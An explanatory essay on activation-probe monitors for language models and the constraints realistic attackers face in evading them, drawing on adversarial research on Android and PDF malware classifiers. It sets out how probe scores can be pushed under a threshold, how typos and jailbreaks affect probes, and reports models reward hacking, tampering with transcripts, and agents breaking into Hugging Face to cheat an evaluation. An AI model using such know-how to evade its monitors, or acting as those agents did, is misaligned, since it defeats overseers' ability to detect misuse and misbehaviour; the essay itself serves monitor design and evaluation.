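# Realistic attacker constraints for evading monitors that read a model's internal activations

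## Activation monitors and what it means to evade one

An activation monitor reads the numbers a language model computes while it runs and flags patterns that developers want to catch. These patterns may indicate misuse, such as a user asking for help breaking into a network, or misbehaviour by the model, such as cheating on a task. Google, Anthropic and several smaller companies have built such monitors, mostly because they cost very little to run.

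People will try to evade any monitor that blocks something they want, so researchers attack their own monitors to see how well they resist evasion. Many of these tests change the model's activations directly, but an ordinary chatbot user can only type text, perhaps upload a file, and read the reply. The tests therefore don't establish whether a monitor that fails when a researcher edits the activations would also fail against such a user. Malware researchers faced the same question about their classifiers years earlier, and much of what they learned applies here.

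### What a probe reads

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model starts with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 of them. Each layer computes an update from the vector at that position and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the update to what was already there:

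new vector = old vector + update

Activations are the vectors a model computes at each layer for each token it reads or writes. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, where most monitors read activations. A forward pass is one run through all the layers.

The model's weights and the tokens determine the activations, apart from small rounding differences. Each position also depends on the ones before it, so changing one word early in a request can shift the activations at every later token. A user trying to evade a monitor can therefore influence the activations a great deal, but only through the text.

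The commonest activation monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. A linear probe is the simplest version. It multiplies each number in the activation vector x by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w · x + b

The system flags the token or the conversation if the score is above a chosen threshold. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far x lies along it. Developers often rescale the score to between 0 and 1, which doesn't change the ranking. To find w and b, they run labelled conversations through the language model, record the activations, and adjust only w and b, not the model itself, until harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low.

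A probe scores each token, so the monitor needs a way to combine those scores into one for the whole conversation. The obvious choices are the average and the maximum. Suppose 10 tokens in a 1,000-token conversation score 4 and the other 990 score −1. The average is −0.95 and the maximum is 4, so with a threshold of 0, the average misses the conversation and the maximum flags it. But the maximum can also flag a harmless conversation because of a single high-scoring token.

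The best way to combine tokens depends on what the probe is for. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried six ways. Plain averaging and two kinds of weighted averaging did best, and using only the last token did consistently badly. Their explanation is that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. Google's engineers moved towards maximum-based designs to handle a different case, a short harmful request inside a very long document.

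Probes can also carry information forward from token to token. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe of about 350,000 parameters that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe keeps a running state, so each token's score also reflects the earlier conversation. On one harmful request, the score climbs from near zero over 19 tokens until it crosses the threshold, and the system can step in at that token.

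### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful cases it fails to flag. Moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other, so a claim that an attack "evades the monitor 80% of the time" is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the threshold used.

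In an invented example, a probe scores fifteen conversations. The ten harmless ones score 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. The five harmful ones score 0.35, 0.45, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.95. An attacker then finds a way to lower every harmful score by 0.20.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate, no attack | Miss rate, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
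| 0.70 | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The probe and the attack are the same in every row. A miss rate of 80% appears twice, once with the attack and once without it, so a reported 80% can't be attributed to the attack unless the false positive rate is also known. To measure an attack's effect, an evaluator has to fix the false positive rate, then compare the miss rate with and without the attack.

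The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%, against 55% for the best language model they prompted or fine-tuned to do the same job. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless recordings of agents at work, and at that setting their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. A monitor built on the language model Kimi K3, which reads only the text, caught 72.7%. The two probes' detection rates are not directly comparable because the tasks and thresholds differ, and because Alfano and colleagues counted harmful passages while McKenzie and colleagues counted whole interactions.

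McKenzie's group tested monitors on sets that were half high-stakes, but harm is much rarer in real use. In a million conversations of which 100 are harmful, a monitor with their figures would catch 43 of the 100 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. They sensibly conclude that neither their probe nor most of the text monitors could work alone where a false positive affects a user. They propose a cascade, in which the probe screens everything and passes uncertain cases to a slower, more expensive model. An attacker facing a cascade has to get past the whole system, so a test of the probe alone measures only part of what evasion requires.

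### Why developers use probes

The main reason to monitor activations rather than text is that it takes less compute. A text monitor is usually a second language model that rereads the whole conversation, while a probe reuses numbers the first model has already computed. McKenzie's group estimated that probes used about a millionth of the compute of medium-sized language models that performed about as well. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a linear probe matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, with almost no added compute. Reflection's more elaborate probe cut output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but it also used one additional graphics processor.

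A newer reason is that text may be getting less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning internally, a monitor that reads only the text will miss more of it.

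Probes are already in use, or close to it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put probes for cyber misuse into public versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of a linear probe as the first screen in its defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The system ran in shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without acting on the scores. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect a model gaming its task during training.

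McKenzie's group trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions, conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Nobody in particular is trying to evade these probes. The group had GPT-4o write the training conversations and discarded examples that a simple classifier could label by counting telltale words. They then trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental health conversations and tool use. Training on as few as 32 examples from the setting where a probe would run improved it noticeably. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the scores partly measure how well a probe reproduces GPT-4o's judgement, though the group checked a sample by hand and found good agreement. They also wrote about 100 adversarial cases, including serious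 requests disguised as jokes, which are a useful spot check but a much weaker test than a determined attacker would provide.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, looks for reward hacking, which a model might try to hide from a monitor. Reward hacking means collecting the reward for a task without doing what the developers wanted, for instance by copying the answer key. Across three open models and three benchmarks for agents, Goodfire found it in 50–96% of recorded attempts. It counts reward hacking broadly, with examples that include a model recognising that it is in an evaluation and a model reciting a solution from memory. To find an internal signal, the researchers averaged the activations over examples with the behaviour and over examples without it, then took the difference in means. The resulting direction also responded to internet text about gaming a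 speed test and about a program that cheated by hiding information. That is decent evidence that the direction tracks something more general than a quirk of the code examples it came from. Goodfire also reports that its probes catch cases that language models reading the written reasoning miss. The significance of that result depends on the false positive rates of both monitors, for the reason in the table above.

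### Who might evade a monitor

To evade a monitor, a user must keep the score below the threshold and still get the harmful help. The model has to understand the disguised request and agree to answer it, and the answer has to be good enough to use. A user who rewords a harmful request until it is harmless will also lower the score, but in that case the monitor has worked as intended.

The most obvious attacker is a user who can only send input, but what that includes depends on the product. Alfano and colleagues built an automated attacker to generate training data. It can send messages, return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again, rewrite the developer's instructions, and replace a tool's result before the model receives it. Someone using a chat window can send messages and can often go back and edit one. Only a customer who builds on the model directly can rewrite the developer's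 instructions. An outsider who controls a web page that an agent opens can do roughly the equivalent of replacing a tool's result. Each of these actions changes what the model reads, and the model then computes its activations in the usual way.

Other people can alter the weights or the activations. Researchers do this in tests, and an insider at an AI company might do it maliciously. Anyone who downloads an open model can do it too, though a person running the model on their own machine has little need to evade a monitor they can delete. A more difficult case is a customer who changes the weights by fine-tuning the model, meaning training it further on their own data, while the provider keeps running the monitor.

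The monitored model can also be the attacker. It cannot directly overwrite its activations, but the tokens it writes become part of its input and so affect its later activations, and training may change how it represents what it is doing. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire notes that models involved tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Tampering with a transcript is very different from controlling activations, but it does show models acting to hide what they have done.

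A test that edits activations directly gives the attacker a power that a user who can only enter text lacks. This is a large advantage against a linear probe, because anyone who has the probe's weights can calculate the smallest edit needed to evade it. If a conversation scores s and the threshold is τ, the shortest edit that lowers the score to the threshold has length (s − τ)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector w, and points in the direction opposite to w. But the formula doesn't show whether any text could produce the edited vector, or whether the model would still give the harmful answer if it did.

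Security researchers call the two settings feature space and problem space. Feature space contains the numerical vectors a classifier takes as input, which for an activation monitor are the activations. Problem space contains the real objects those vectors come from, such as programs, files or conversations. The forward pass computes activations from a conversation, but no comparable computation turns activations back into a conversation.

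Tests in feature space can understate the danger from users as well as exaggerate it, so a monitor that survives them isn't necessarily safe. Researchers usually limit how far an edit can move the activations, but users have no such limit. Rewriting a whole request may move the activations much further than any edit the tests allowed, and in directions nobody tested.

Testing on recorded attacks also leaves a gap, even when every recording is a real conversation, because a recorded attack doesn't change in response to the monitor. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks on Beam from the security company Gray Swan and estimated that the probe would cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But an attacker blocked by the probe would have tried something else. Researchers studying Android malware used four constraints to describe what else a real attacker could try and what would have to stay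 true of the attack afterwards.

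## Android malware and the four limits on a real attacker

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out these four constraints and uses them to design an attack on classifiers for Android apps. Researchers had already attacked classifiers of images, speech, PDFs and Windows programs, but each group had its own idea of a realistic attack, which made the results hard to compare. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) credits Pierazzi's group with the first general mathematical account of attacks on real objects.

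### Features and the apps behind them

DREBIN, one of the attacked classifiers, represents an app as a long list of zeros and ones. Each number indicates whether the app contains a particular item, such as a certain web address or permission to send text messages. DREBIN then computes a weighted sum of these numbers, as a linear probe does, and labels the app malware if the sum is above zero.

The step from the app to the numbers is the feature mapping:

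x = φ(z)

Here z is the app and x is its feature vector. Pierazzi and colleagues define the mapping from z to x broadly enough to include features that a neural network computes internally, so the definition covers activations.

A feature-space attack starts from a feature vector x and looks for a change δ that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ. The change has to stay within limits that the paper calls Ω. For example, Ω might allow turning a 0 into a 1 but not the reverse, or cap the total size of the change. This calculation only produces a feature vector, so the attacker still has to find an app whose features are x + δ, and there is no general way to do that. Many different apps share the same feature vector, and some vectors don't belong to any working app.

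### The four constraints

A problem-space attack changes the app itself. The attacker applies a change T to an app z to make the classifier mislabel the changed app's features, φ(T(z)). The changed app T(z) must also meet four constraints.

Available transformations are the changes an attacker can make to the real object. For example, someone altering a digital image can only set each pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255. Someone altering malware may choose only to add code, because removing code could break the program.

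Preserved semantics are the properties the object must keep after the attacker changes it. Altered malware, for example, must still do its damage. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues count the original and altered programs as equivalent if they give the same results on every test in a chosen set. This makes the constraint checkable, but a weak set of tests will pass broken programs.

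Plausibility requires the changed object to look ordinary when someone inspects it. This is hard to check automatically. In earlier work on disguising who wrote a piece of source code, researchers surveyed developers on whether the altered code looked human-written.

Robustness to preprocessing is the requirement that the change survives cleaning or filtering before classification. A defender might compress an image, filter noise out of a recording or delete code that never runs. The formal definition is that the cleaning step A leaves the altered object exactly as it was:

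A(T(z)) = T(z)

An attacker can still succeed if cleaning alters the object somewhat, as long as the score stays below the threshold afterwards. In the extended version of the paper, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replaced this constraint with "absent artifacts", the requirement that the change leave no telltale traces.

### Side-effect features

Real changes rarely alter only the features the attacker has in mind. To add one call to a system function, a programmer also has to supply valid inputs for it and import the code it depends on, and each of these may switch on further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η, so the altered app has the features

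φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Suppose a classifier has two features, weights w = (3, 4) and constant b = −5, and flags any object that scores above 0. A malicious object with features x = (3, 4) scores 3·3 + 4·4 − 5 = 20. In feature space, the attacker picks the change (−3, −3), which gives (0, 1) and a score of 3·0 + 4·1 − 5 = −1, so the attack evades the classifier. But if the real edit also adds (2, 0), the features become (2, 1), the score is 3·2 + 4·1 − 5 = 5, and the classifier flags the object.

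Side effects can sometimes help the attacker. An unwanted change of (0, −1) would have lowered the score further, to −5. An attacker who expects harmful side effects can aim well past the threshold. The change (−3, −5) gives a score of −9 in feature space, and the unwanted (2, 0) then raises it only to −3, which still evades detection.

In software, the attacker usually can't calculate η beforehand because the same code can have different side effects in different programs.

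### When a feature-space attack implies a real one

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems relating real attacks to feature-space attacks. By Theorem 1, a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under Ω. To prove this, suppose that some valid change to the app evades the classifier. That change moves the app's features. Since Ω follows from the constraints on real objects and is never stricter than they are, it allows the same movement in feature space, where it also evades the classifier.

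This is the best argument for testing in feature space, but it holds only if Ω is loose enough. A tester who caps the size of δ at a convenient number may rule out changes that a real attacker can make, in which case the theorem does not apply. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier Android study for limiting the attacker to 20 changed features, though an attacker could add many more. Researchers who edit activations usually set a similar cap. The theorem also requires that no feature-space attack exists, and failing to find one does not prove this.

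A successful feature-space attack guarantees that a real attack exists if real changes can produce every feature change that Ω allows (Theorem 2). The attacker takes the δ that evades the classifier and makes the real change that produces δ with no side effects. The proof builds this change one feature at a time. Digital images come close to meeting the condition when the features are pixels, because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

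Theorem 2's condition is much stronger than an attacker needs. A single evading change is enough if the attacker can find it and make it. Pierazzi and colleagues require that the attacker be able to make every evading change, because an attacker may never find the one that works. In the two-number example, suppose the only real edit available changes the features by (−1, −5). The condition is then far from met, but this edit gives a score of −3 and evades the classifier. For the same reason, a proof that users can't produce most edited activations wouldn't show that a monitor is safe.

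### The Android experiment and a retest

The attacker in the experiment knew everything about the classifier but could only add to an app. The added code came from benign apps, which made it plausible. This code was meant never to run, so that the malware would behave as before, but it also had to survive tools that delete unused code. As a basic check, Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone.

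The experiments used 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus scanners. An app counted as benign if no scanner flagged it and as malicious if at least four did.

Pierazzi's group attacked DREBIN and a hardened version called Sec-SVM, which spreads its weights more evenly across the features so that an attacker has to change more of them. The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps. Without any attack, DREBIN caught 5,330 of these and Sec-SVM caught 4,108, so DREBIN missed 10% of the malware and Sec-SVM missed 31%. The group then attacked only the apps that each classifier had caught.

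Every altered app that the researchers managed to build evaded its target classifier, whether that was DREBIN or the hardened Sec-SVM. This was true both when the attack stopped just past the decision threshold and when it went further. The 100% evasion rate excludes apps that failed to build. Between 73% and 90% built successfully, depending on the classifier and the version of the attack, and the researchers blamed bugs in a research tool for the rest. Altering an app usually took under 100 seconds. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but by general statistics the altered apps looked about as ordinary as those that evaded DREBIN. Counting changed features had therefore made the hardening look more effective than it was.

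In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) reran the original code on 100 malicious apps and got much worse results. The code built 4 altered apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM. After they repaired an incompatibility between two pieces of software, all 100 apps installed, but none of the 50 they tried on a phone ran properly. After a second repair, all 50 ran, and 32 or 38 of them (the paper gives both figures) still behaved like the original. The attack's side effects were also larger than its own estimate, with 20.7 features changed per app against DREBIN instead of 5.0.

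An installation test can't detect most of these failures. Scano and colleagues used a stricter test. They ran the original and altered apps on a phone and compared which system functions each called. Their attack makes smaller changes and can disguise parts of an app as well as add to it. It evaded DREBIN and Sec-SVM every time, and 46 of the 50 apps they checked kept their behaviour. So Pierazzi was right that both classifiers are easy to evade, even though the attack behind that conclusion was less reliable than it seemed.

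The newer attack had to change an average of 1.0 features against DREBIN and 6.2 against Sec-SVM, the same as a feature-space attack that ignores side effects. Much of the apparent gap between editing feature values and editing real apps had therefore come from weaknesses in earlier tools. Similarly, if the prompts researchers have found so far for language models achieve less than edited activations do, a better search for prompts might narrow the gap.

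Malware researchers now often test the two kinds of attack separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a contest with one track for each, and a detector can enter either track only if it flags at most 1% of benign apps.

The constraints can also help defenders. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) treat a feature-space attack as only a theoretical upper bound and assume, as Pierazzi's group did, that the attacker can only add to an app. They then build a detector whose score can never fall when an app gains features, and none of the five families of attack they tried evaded it. The two-number classifier has the same property because both its weights are positive, so an attacker who can only increase the numbers can never lower the score. DREBIN gives some features negative weights, so an attacker can lower its score by adding benign code. The guarantee covers only attackers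 who add features. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also remove or disguise features, but they leave those attacks out of scope.

### The same elements in a language model

Each part of the framework has a counterpart for a monitor that reads activations.

| Element | Android classifier | Activation monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Real object | An app | A conversation, with any files and tool results |
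| Feature mapping | Software that lists what the app contains | The forward pass, up to the layer the probe reads |
| Available transformations | Adding code, perhaps disguising it | Whatever the interface lets the attacker write, edit or upload |
| Preserved semantics | The malware still does its damage | The attacker still gets the harmful help |
| Plausibility | An analyst would take it for an ordinary app | Anyone who reads the conversation would find it ordinary |
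| Preprocessing | Deleting unused code | Standardising characters, resizing images |
| Side-effect features | Features that come along with the added code | Shifts in the activations beyond the one the attacker wanted |

Attackers who can only add text are less common here, since most users can rewrite their whole request. One example is an outsider whose text reaches the model after the user's request. Herzog and colleagues' reasoning partly applies to that case. They have the detector take the maximum of its evidence instead of the sum, because benign additions can cancel malicious evidence in a sum. In a model that reads from left to right, later text can't change the activations at earlier tokens. If a probe takes the maximum score over all tokens, text added after a high-scoring passage can't lower the result, though it can lower an average. Taking the maximum doesn't give the same protection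 against text placed before the passage, which can still change the passage's activations.

How much plausibility matters depends on who reads the text. A user can send very strange text in a private chat that no person or text monitor reads. But if a cascade passes suspicious conversations to a second model or a human reviewer, strange text can give the attack away.

For preprocessing, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests comparing the raw input with a version in standard Unicode characters, counting invisible characters, and watching for text that breaks into unusually many tokens. If a system only logs these signs, they are closer to a plausibility check than to preprocessing. The attacker's change has to survive standardisation only if the system passes the standardised text to the model.

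Side effects are easy to measure in a language model, and they can be large. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied ordinary typing errors in three small open models. A single neighbouring-key typo rotated the activation vector at the affected token by 43–56° on average. For comparison, the vectors at the end of two different prompts were about 35° apart in one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B. The typo's effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

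They then trained a probe to read only the last token of the user's message in that model. With about three typing errors per message, many of them near the end, the share of malicious messages it caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false positive rate of 1%. Probes that read the whole message lost at most half a percentage point. With heavier errors throughout the message, the best whole-message designs lost almost 4 points, and one that gave every token equal weight lost 17.

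### Discrete text and nearly continuous images

Evading an Android malware detector is hard because the software that extracts an app's features provides no gradient to show which small change to the input would lower the score fastest. A neural network does provide a gradient, so an attacker who has the weights of the model and the probe can trace the score back through every layer to the vectors that represent the input tokens.

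But those vectors come from a fixed list with one entry per token. A small step from the vector for "house" in the direction of the gradient usually doesn't land on another token's vector. The attacker has to switch to a different token, which moves the vector much further and in a somewhat different direction. That jump is a side effect in the framework's sense. Pierazzi and colleagues list no side-effect features for the text attack in their comparison of earlier work. This makes sense if the attacker searches over words directly, but not if the attacker starts with a desired activation and looks for words that produce it.

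The condition in Theorem 2 can't hold for text if activations are real numbers and Ω allows any small edit. A context window holds a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Even a tiny region of activation space contains infinitely many points. But an attacker only needs to reach one point that has a low score and leads to a useful answer. A low score is a single requirement on a vector of thousands of numbers, and the attacker has an enormous number of conversations to choose from.

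Images and audio weaken the limit further. A pixel can take only 256 values per colour, but these are so closely spaced that rounding barely alters a change calculated from a gradient, and one photograph contains millions of pixel values. A user who uploads an image therefore has far finer control over the activations than one who types. This control still doesn't meet the conditions of Theorem 2 for an activation monitor, because setting every pixel freely isn't the same as setting every activation freely. But it does make a monitor's results on text alone weak evidence of how well the monitor would work on images.

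Preprocessing matters more for these inputs. Resizing or compressing an image can destroy a pattern of tiny changes. The audio attack in Pierazzi and colleagues' comparison survived MP3 compression but failed when the audio was played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

### Activations affect the answer

DREBIN's features only describe an app, and the phone doesn't use them to run it. An attacker can therefore add a hundred benign features through code that never executes, and the malware still works. Activations are different because the model uses them to produce its answer, so changing them to lower the probe's score may also change the answer. If an attacker makes the model represent a harmful request as harmless, the model might not give the harmful answer the attacker wanted.

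This gives an activation monitor some protection that DREBIN lacks, though how much depends on what the probe reads. A probe may rely on a direction in the activations that correlates with harmful requests but has little effect on the answers. An attacker could then shift the activations along that direction without changing the answer much. The typing errors show that this is possible to some extent. David and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the models' replies with and without the lighter errors, and it judged 82–96% of them substantively the same, depending on the model and on whether the request was harmful. Large local changes in the activations usually didn't change the substance of the answer. However, those changes faded quickly, and the most affected probe read activations close to the errors. A change that persisted through the whole request might damage the answer more.

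Malware researchers can't run an edited DREBIN vector to see whether the malware still works, because there is no program behind it. But activations affect a model's behaviour, so a researcher who edits them can let the model continue from the edited state and read the answer. A feature-space test of an activation monitor can therefore check preserved semantics, although it can't establish that any user could have produced the edit.

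### Preserving the request or the answer

For malware, what has to survive the change is fairly clear. In a conversation, it could be the meaning of the request or the usefulness of the answer, and a change can preserve one without the other. David and colleagues tested heavier errors as well as the lighter ones. Across 594 pairs of replies, the judge found that the model had understood the same request in 94.6% of cases but had given an equivalent answer in only 76.6%. So in at least 18% of the pairs, the model understood the same request but gave an answer that wasn't equivalent. Of the 294 pairs with harmful requests, 12 switched from an answer to a refusal and 15 from a refusal to an answer.

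*SECA* (2025) looks for rewordings of a prompt that make a model state falsehoods. Each rewording must mean the same as the original, as judged by a language model, and read coherently to a person. These rules suit its purpose, because the worry is that an ordinary user might ask an innocent question in words that happen to trigger a falsehood.

These limits suit misuse less well. Someone who wants dangerous instructions has no reason to keep the original request if a quite different one gets the same information. A test that allows only rewordings with the same meaning would exclude that attacker and make the monitor look safer than it is. The test could also make the monitor look less safe than it is, by counting an attack as successful when the reworded request evades the monitor but the model refuses or gives a poor answer.

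The usefulness of the answer is a better standard for misuse, but it is harder to measure, because judging whether a dangerous answer would work takes expertise and nobody should try it out. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training or instructing models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. It then applied eight existing jailbreaks and compared the accuracy of the answers with the original model's accuracy. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while others got past the refusal but lost up to 92% of the original accuracy. A test that counted only refusals would have rated many of these jailbreaks about equally successful, just as a test that checked only whether an altered app installs would count broken malware as working.

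When the monitored model is itself the attacker, there may be no request to preserve. The attack must instead preserve the behaviour that the monitor is meant to catch. A model that is gaming its task can change what it writes to lower the monitor's score, but it must still collect the reward. If it lowers the score by doing the task honestly, the monitor hasn't missed any gaming.

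## PDF malware and whether a feature-space test can stand in for a real attack

Editing a feature vector is much faster than altering the object it represents. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) report that, for Windows malware, a standard feature-space attack took about 0.002 seconds per example, while an attack that changes real programs took 45 seconds.

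The extra effort of making real attacks matters most when developers harden a classifier, which can take thousands of attacks. They attack the classifier, add the successful attacks to the training data with the correct label, retrain it and repeat. If hardening with edited feature vectors also protected a classifier against real attacks, developers could skip making real ones, and a good score on a feature-space test would be a reason to trust the classifier in use. Developers who use latent adversarial training, which trains a language model to withstand edits to its own activations, hope for similar protection against real attacks.

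### Four PDF detectors and two kinds of hardening

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested both kinds of hardening on detectors of malicious PDFs. A PDF is a tree of objects such as pages, images and scripts, and most of the malicious files in the paper's data contained a script.

Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, use the file's structure. Each feature is 1 if the file has an object at a particular place in the tree and 0 if it doesn't. A third, PDFRate, uses content and metadata, such as the file's size, its author and how often certain keywords occur. The group used two versions of PDFRate. PDFRate-R uses the actual numbers, and PDFRate-B records only whether each number is zero.

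The real attack was EvadeML, which randomly deletes, inserts and swaps objects in a malicious PDF, keeps the most promising variants and repeats this for up to 20 generations. It opens each variant in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the file does. A variant counts as a success only if the detector classifies it as benign and the sandbox still records malicious behaviour.

In the feature-space attack, the attacker looks for the feature vector x that minimises

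f(x) + λ‖x − x_M‖²

where f(x) is the detector's malware score, x_M is the original file's feature vector, and λ sets how much each change costs. If every feature is 0 or 1, the squared distance is just the number of changed features. At λ = 0.005, changing 100 features costs 0.5, so it pays off if it lowers the score by more than that. Nothing in the formula requires the altered file to do any harm, or even to exist.

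Tong's group then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious test files. The table shows the share of these files that the detector still caught.

| Detector | Reads | No hardening | Feature-space hardening | EvadeML hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | Structure, 6,087 features | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | Structure, 961 features | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate-R | Content, 135 features | 2% | 100% | 96% |
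| PDFRate-B | Content, 135 features | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

For the content detectors, hardening against feature-space attacks worked as well as hardening against the real attack, but it left the structural detectors open to attack on about a third of the files. The real attack was the same in every row, so whether feature-space hardening is good enough depends on the features the detector uses.

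An EvadeML attack counted as successful whenever the detector's score fell below zero, regardless of the false positive rate at that threshold. Feature-space hardening also made the detectors worse at telling ordinary malicious files from benign ones at low false positive rates. Some of the added robustness in these figures may therefore come from flagging more files of every kind.

### Conserved features

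A conserved feature is one that an attacker can't change by itself without destroying the malicious function. One example is the feature that records whether a PDF has a script that runs when someone opens it. A feature-space attacker can set this feature to 0, which lowers the detector's score, but the same change in a real file would stop the attack from working. A defender who trains the detector on such examples teaches it to catch harmless files, and it learns less about harmful ones.

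Tong and colleagues looked for conserved features by deleting each object from a malicious file in turn and opening the result in the sandbox. If the file still behaved maliciously, the feature wasn't conserved. They then replaced each remaining candidate with an object from a benign file and checked again, which ruled out more features.

Malicious files work in different ways, so a feature can be essential in one and useless in another. The group pooled the candidates from all the files and dropped any feature if the files that could do without it outnumbered the files that needed it by at least three to one. This left 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for PDFRate-B.

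They then repeated the feature-space hardening, but didn't let the attacker change conserved features. SL2013's robustness rose from 62% to 87%, and Hidost's from 70% to 100%. PDFRate-B stayed at 100% and lost less accuracy on ordinary files than it had without this restriction. Fixing eight of the 6,087 features closed most of the gap between feature-space hardening and hardening against real attacks.

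The choice of which features to fix matters, though, and its effect is hard to predict. The features that involve JavaScript are the obvious choice for an expert. When the group fixed only those, SL2013 reached 100% but Hidost fell to 53%, which is worse than when no features were fixed.

Conserved features also differ from the features that best separate malicious files from benign ones. When the researchers forced a linear classifier to pick the 8 most useful features for SL2013, only 3 of its choices were conserved, and it had to use 510 features before it included all 8 conserved ones. Some features, such as whether the file names an author, predict malware well only because attackers are careless, and an attacker can fix those in seconds. The page tree feature is conserved, but ordinary PDFs have page trees too. A detector that used only the 8 conserved features resisted EvadeML every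 time but performed poorly at low false positive rates.

Hardening a detector with a real attack can leave it vulnerable to a different attack. The detectors hardened with EvadeML in most cases caught nothing from MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, while those hardened in feature space with conserved features fixed caught everything. MalGAN produced feature vectors rather than PDFs, but Tong's group counted it as realistic because adding objects to a PDF is easy. That assumption is generous, since additions often have side effects in Android apps.

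Another attack wrote certain keywords in an alternative encoding that the PDF format allows but PDFRate's feature extractor didn't recognise. The script still worked, but the features no longer showed it. A version of PDFRate-B that used only conserved features caught none of these files. The version hardened in feature space with the conserved features held fixed caught 98%, because it had also learned to use other evidence. So whether a feature is conserved depends on the extractor and on which changes someone has thought to try.

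### Later evidence on whether hardening transfers

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked the same question about text, network traffic and Windows malware, and got three different answers.

For text, they hardened a classifier with an attack that garbles letters and tested it with one that swaps in synonyms. On offensive tweets, it correctly identified 12% of the synonym attacks before hardening and 19% afterwards. Hardening with the synonym attack raised this to 43%. For traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, hardening with a standard feature-space attack gave complete protection against the realistic one. For Windows malware, feature-space hardening raised accuracy against the real attack only from 76.3% to 76.8%, while hardening with the real attack raised it to 95.2%. Using four times as many feature-space examples didn't help.

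The first two results are weaker evidence about feature-space tests than they seem. The garbled text is unrealistic only because a spellchecker fixes most of it, and someone typing into a private chat can garble as many words as they like. The "realistic" botnet attack also edits features, though it obeys rules about how packet counts and sizes fit together. Only the Windows experiment compares edited features with altered objects, and in that experiment hardening a model against edited features did not protect it against altered objects.

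Dyrmishi's group explains the differences by how far each attack moves an example and in what direction. They measured direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The unrealistic and realistic attacks had average similarities of about 0.9 for text and 0.88–0.97 for botnets, but only 0.39 for Windows malware. The Windows attacks also differed in size. The real attack moved examples about 42 times the distance to the nearest benign program, while the feature-space attacks moved them about 0.02 times that distance. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the text attacks matched well on both measures and the hardening still helped only partly.

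One of the researchers' feature-space attacks on Windows malware obeyed every rule they could write down about which features can change and how they depend on each other, but hardening the detector with it didn't help either. The feature-space attack changed only the features that count bytes, while the real attack changed 266 features every time. Forbidding impossible changes isn't enough if the attack also leaves out most of the possible ones. Theorem 1 likewise applies only if the feature-space attacker can do everything a real one can.

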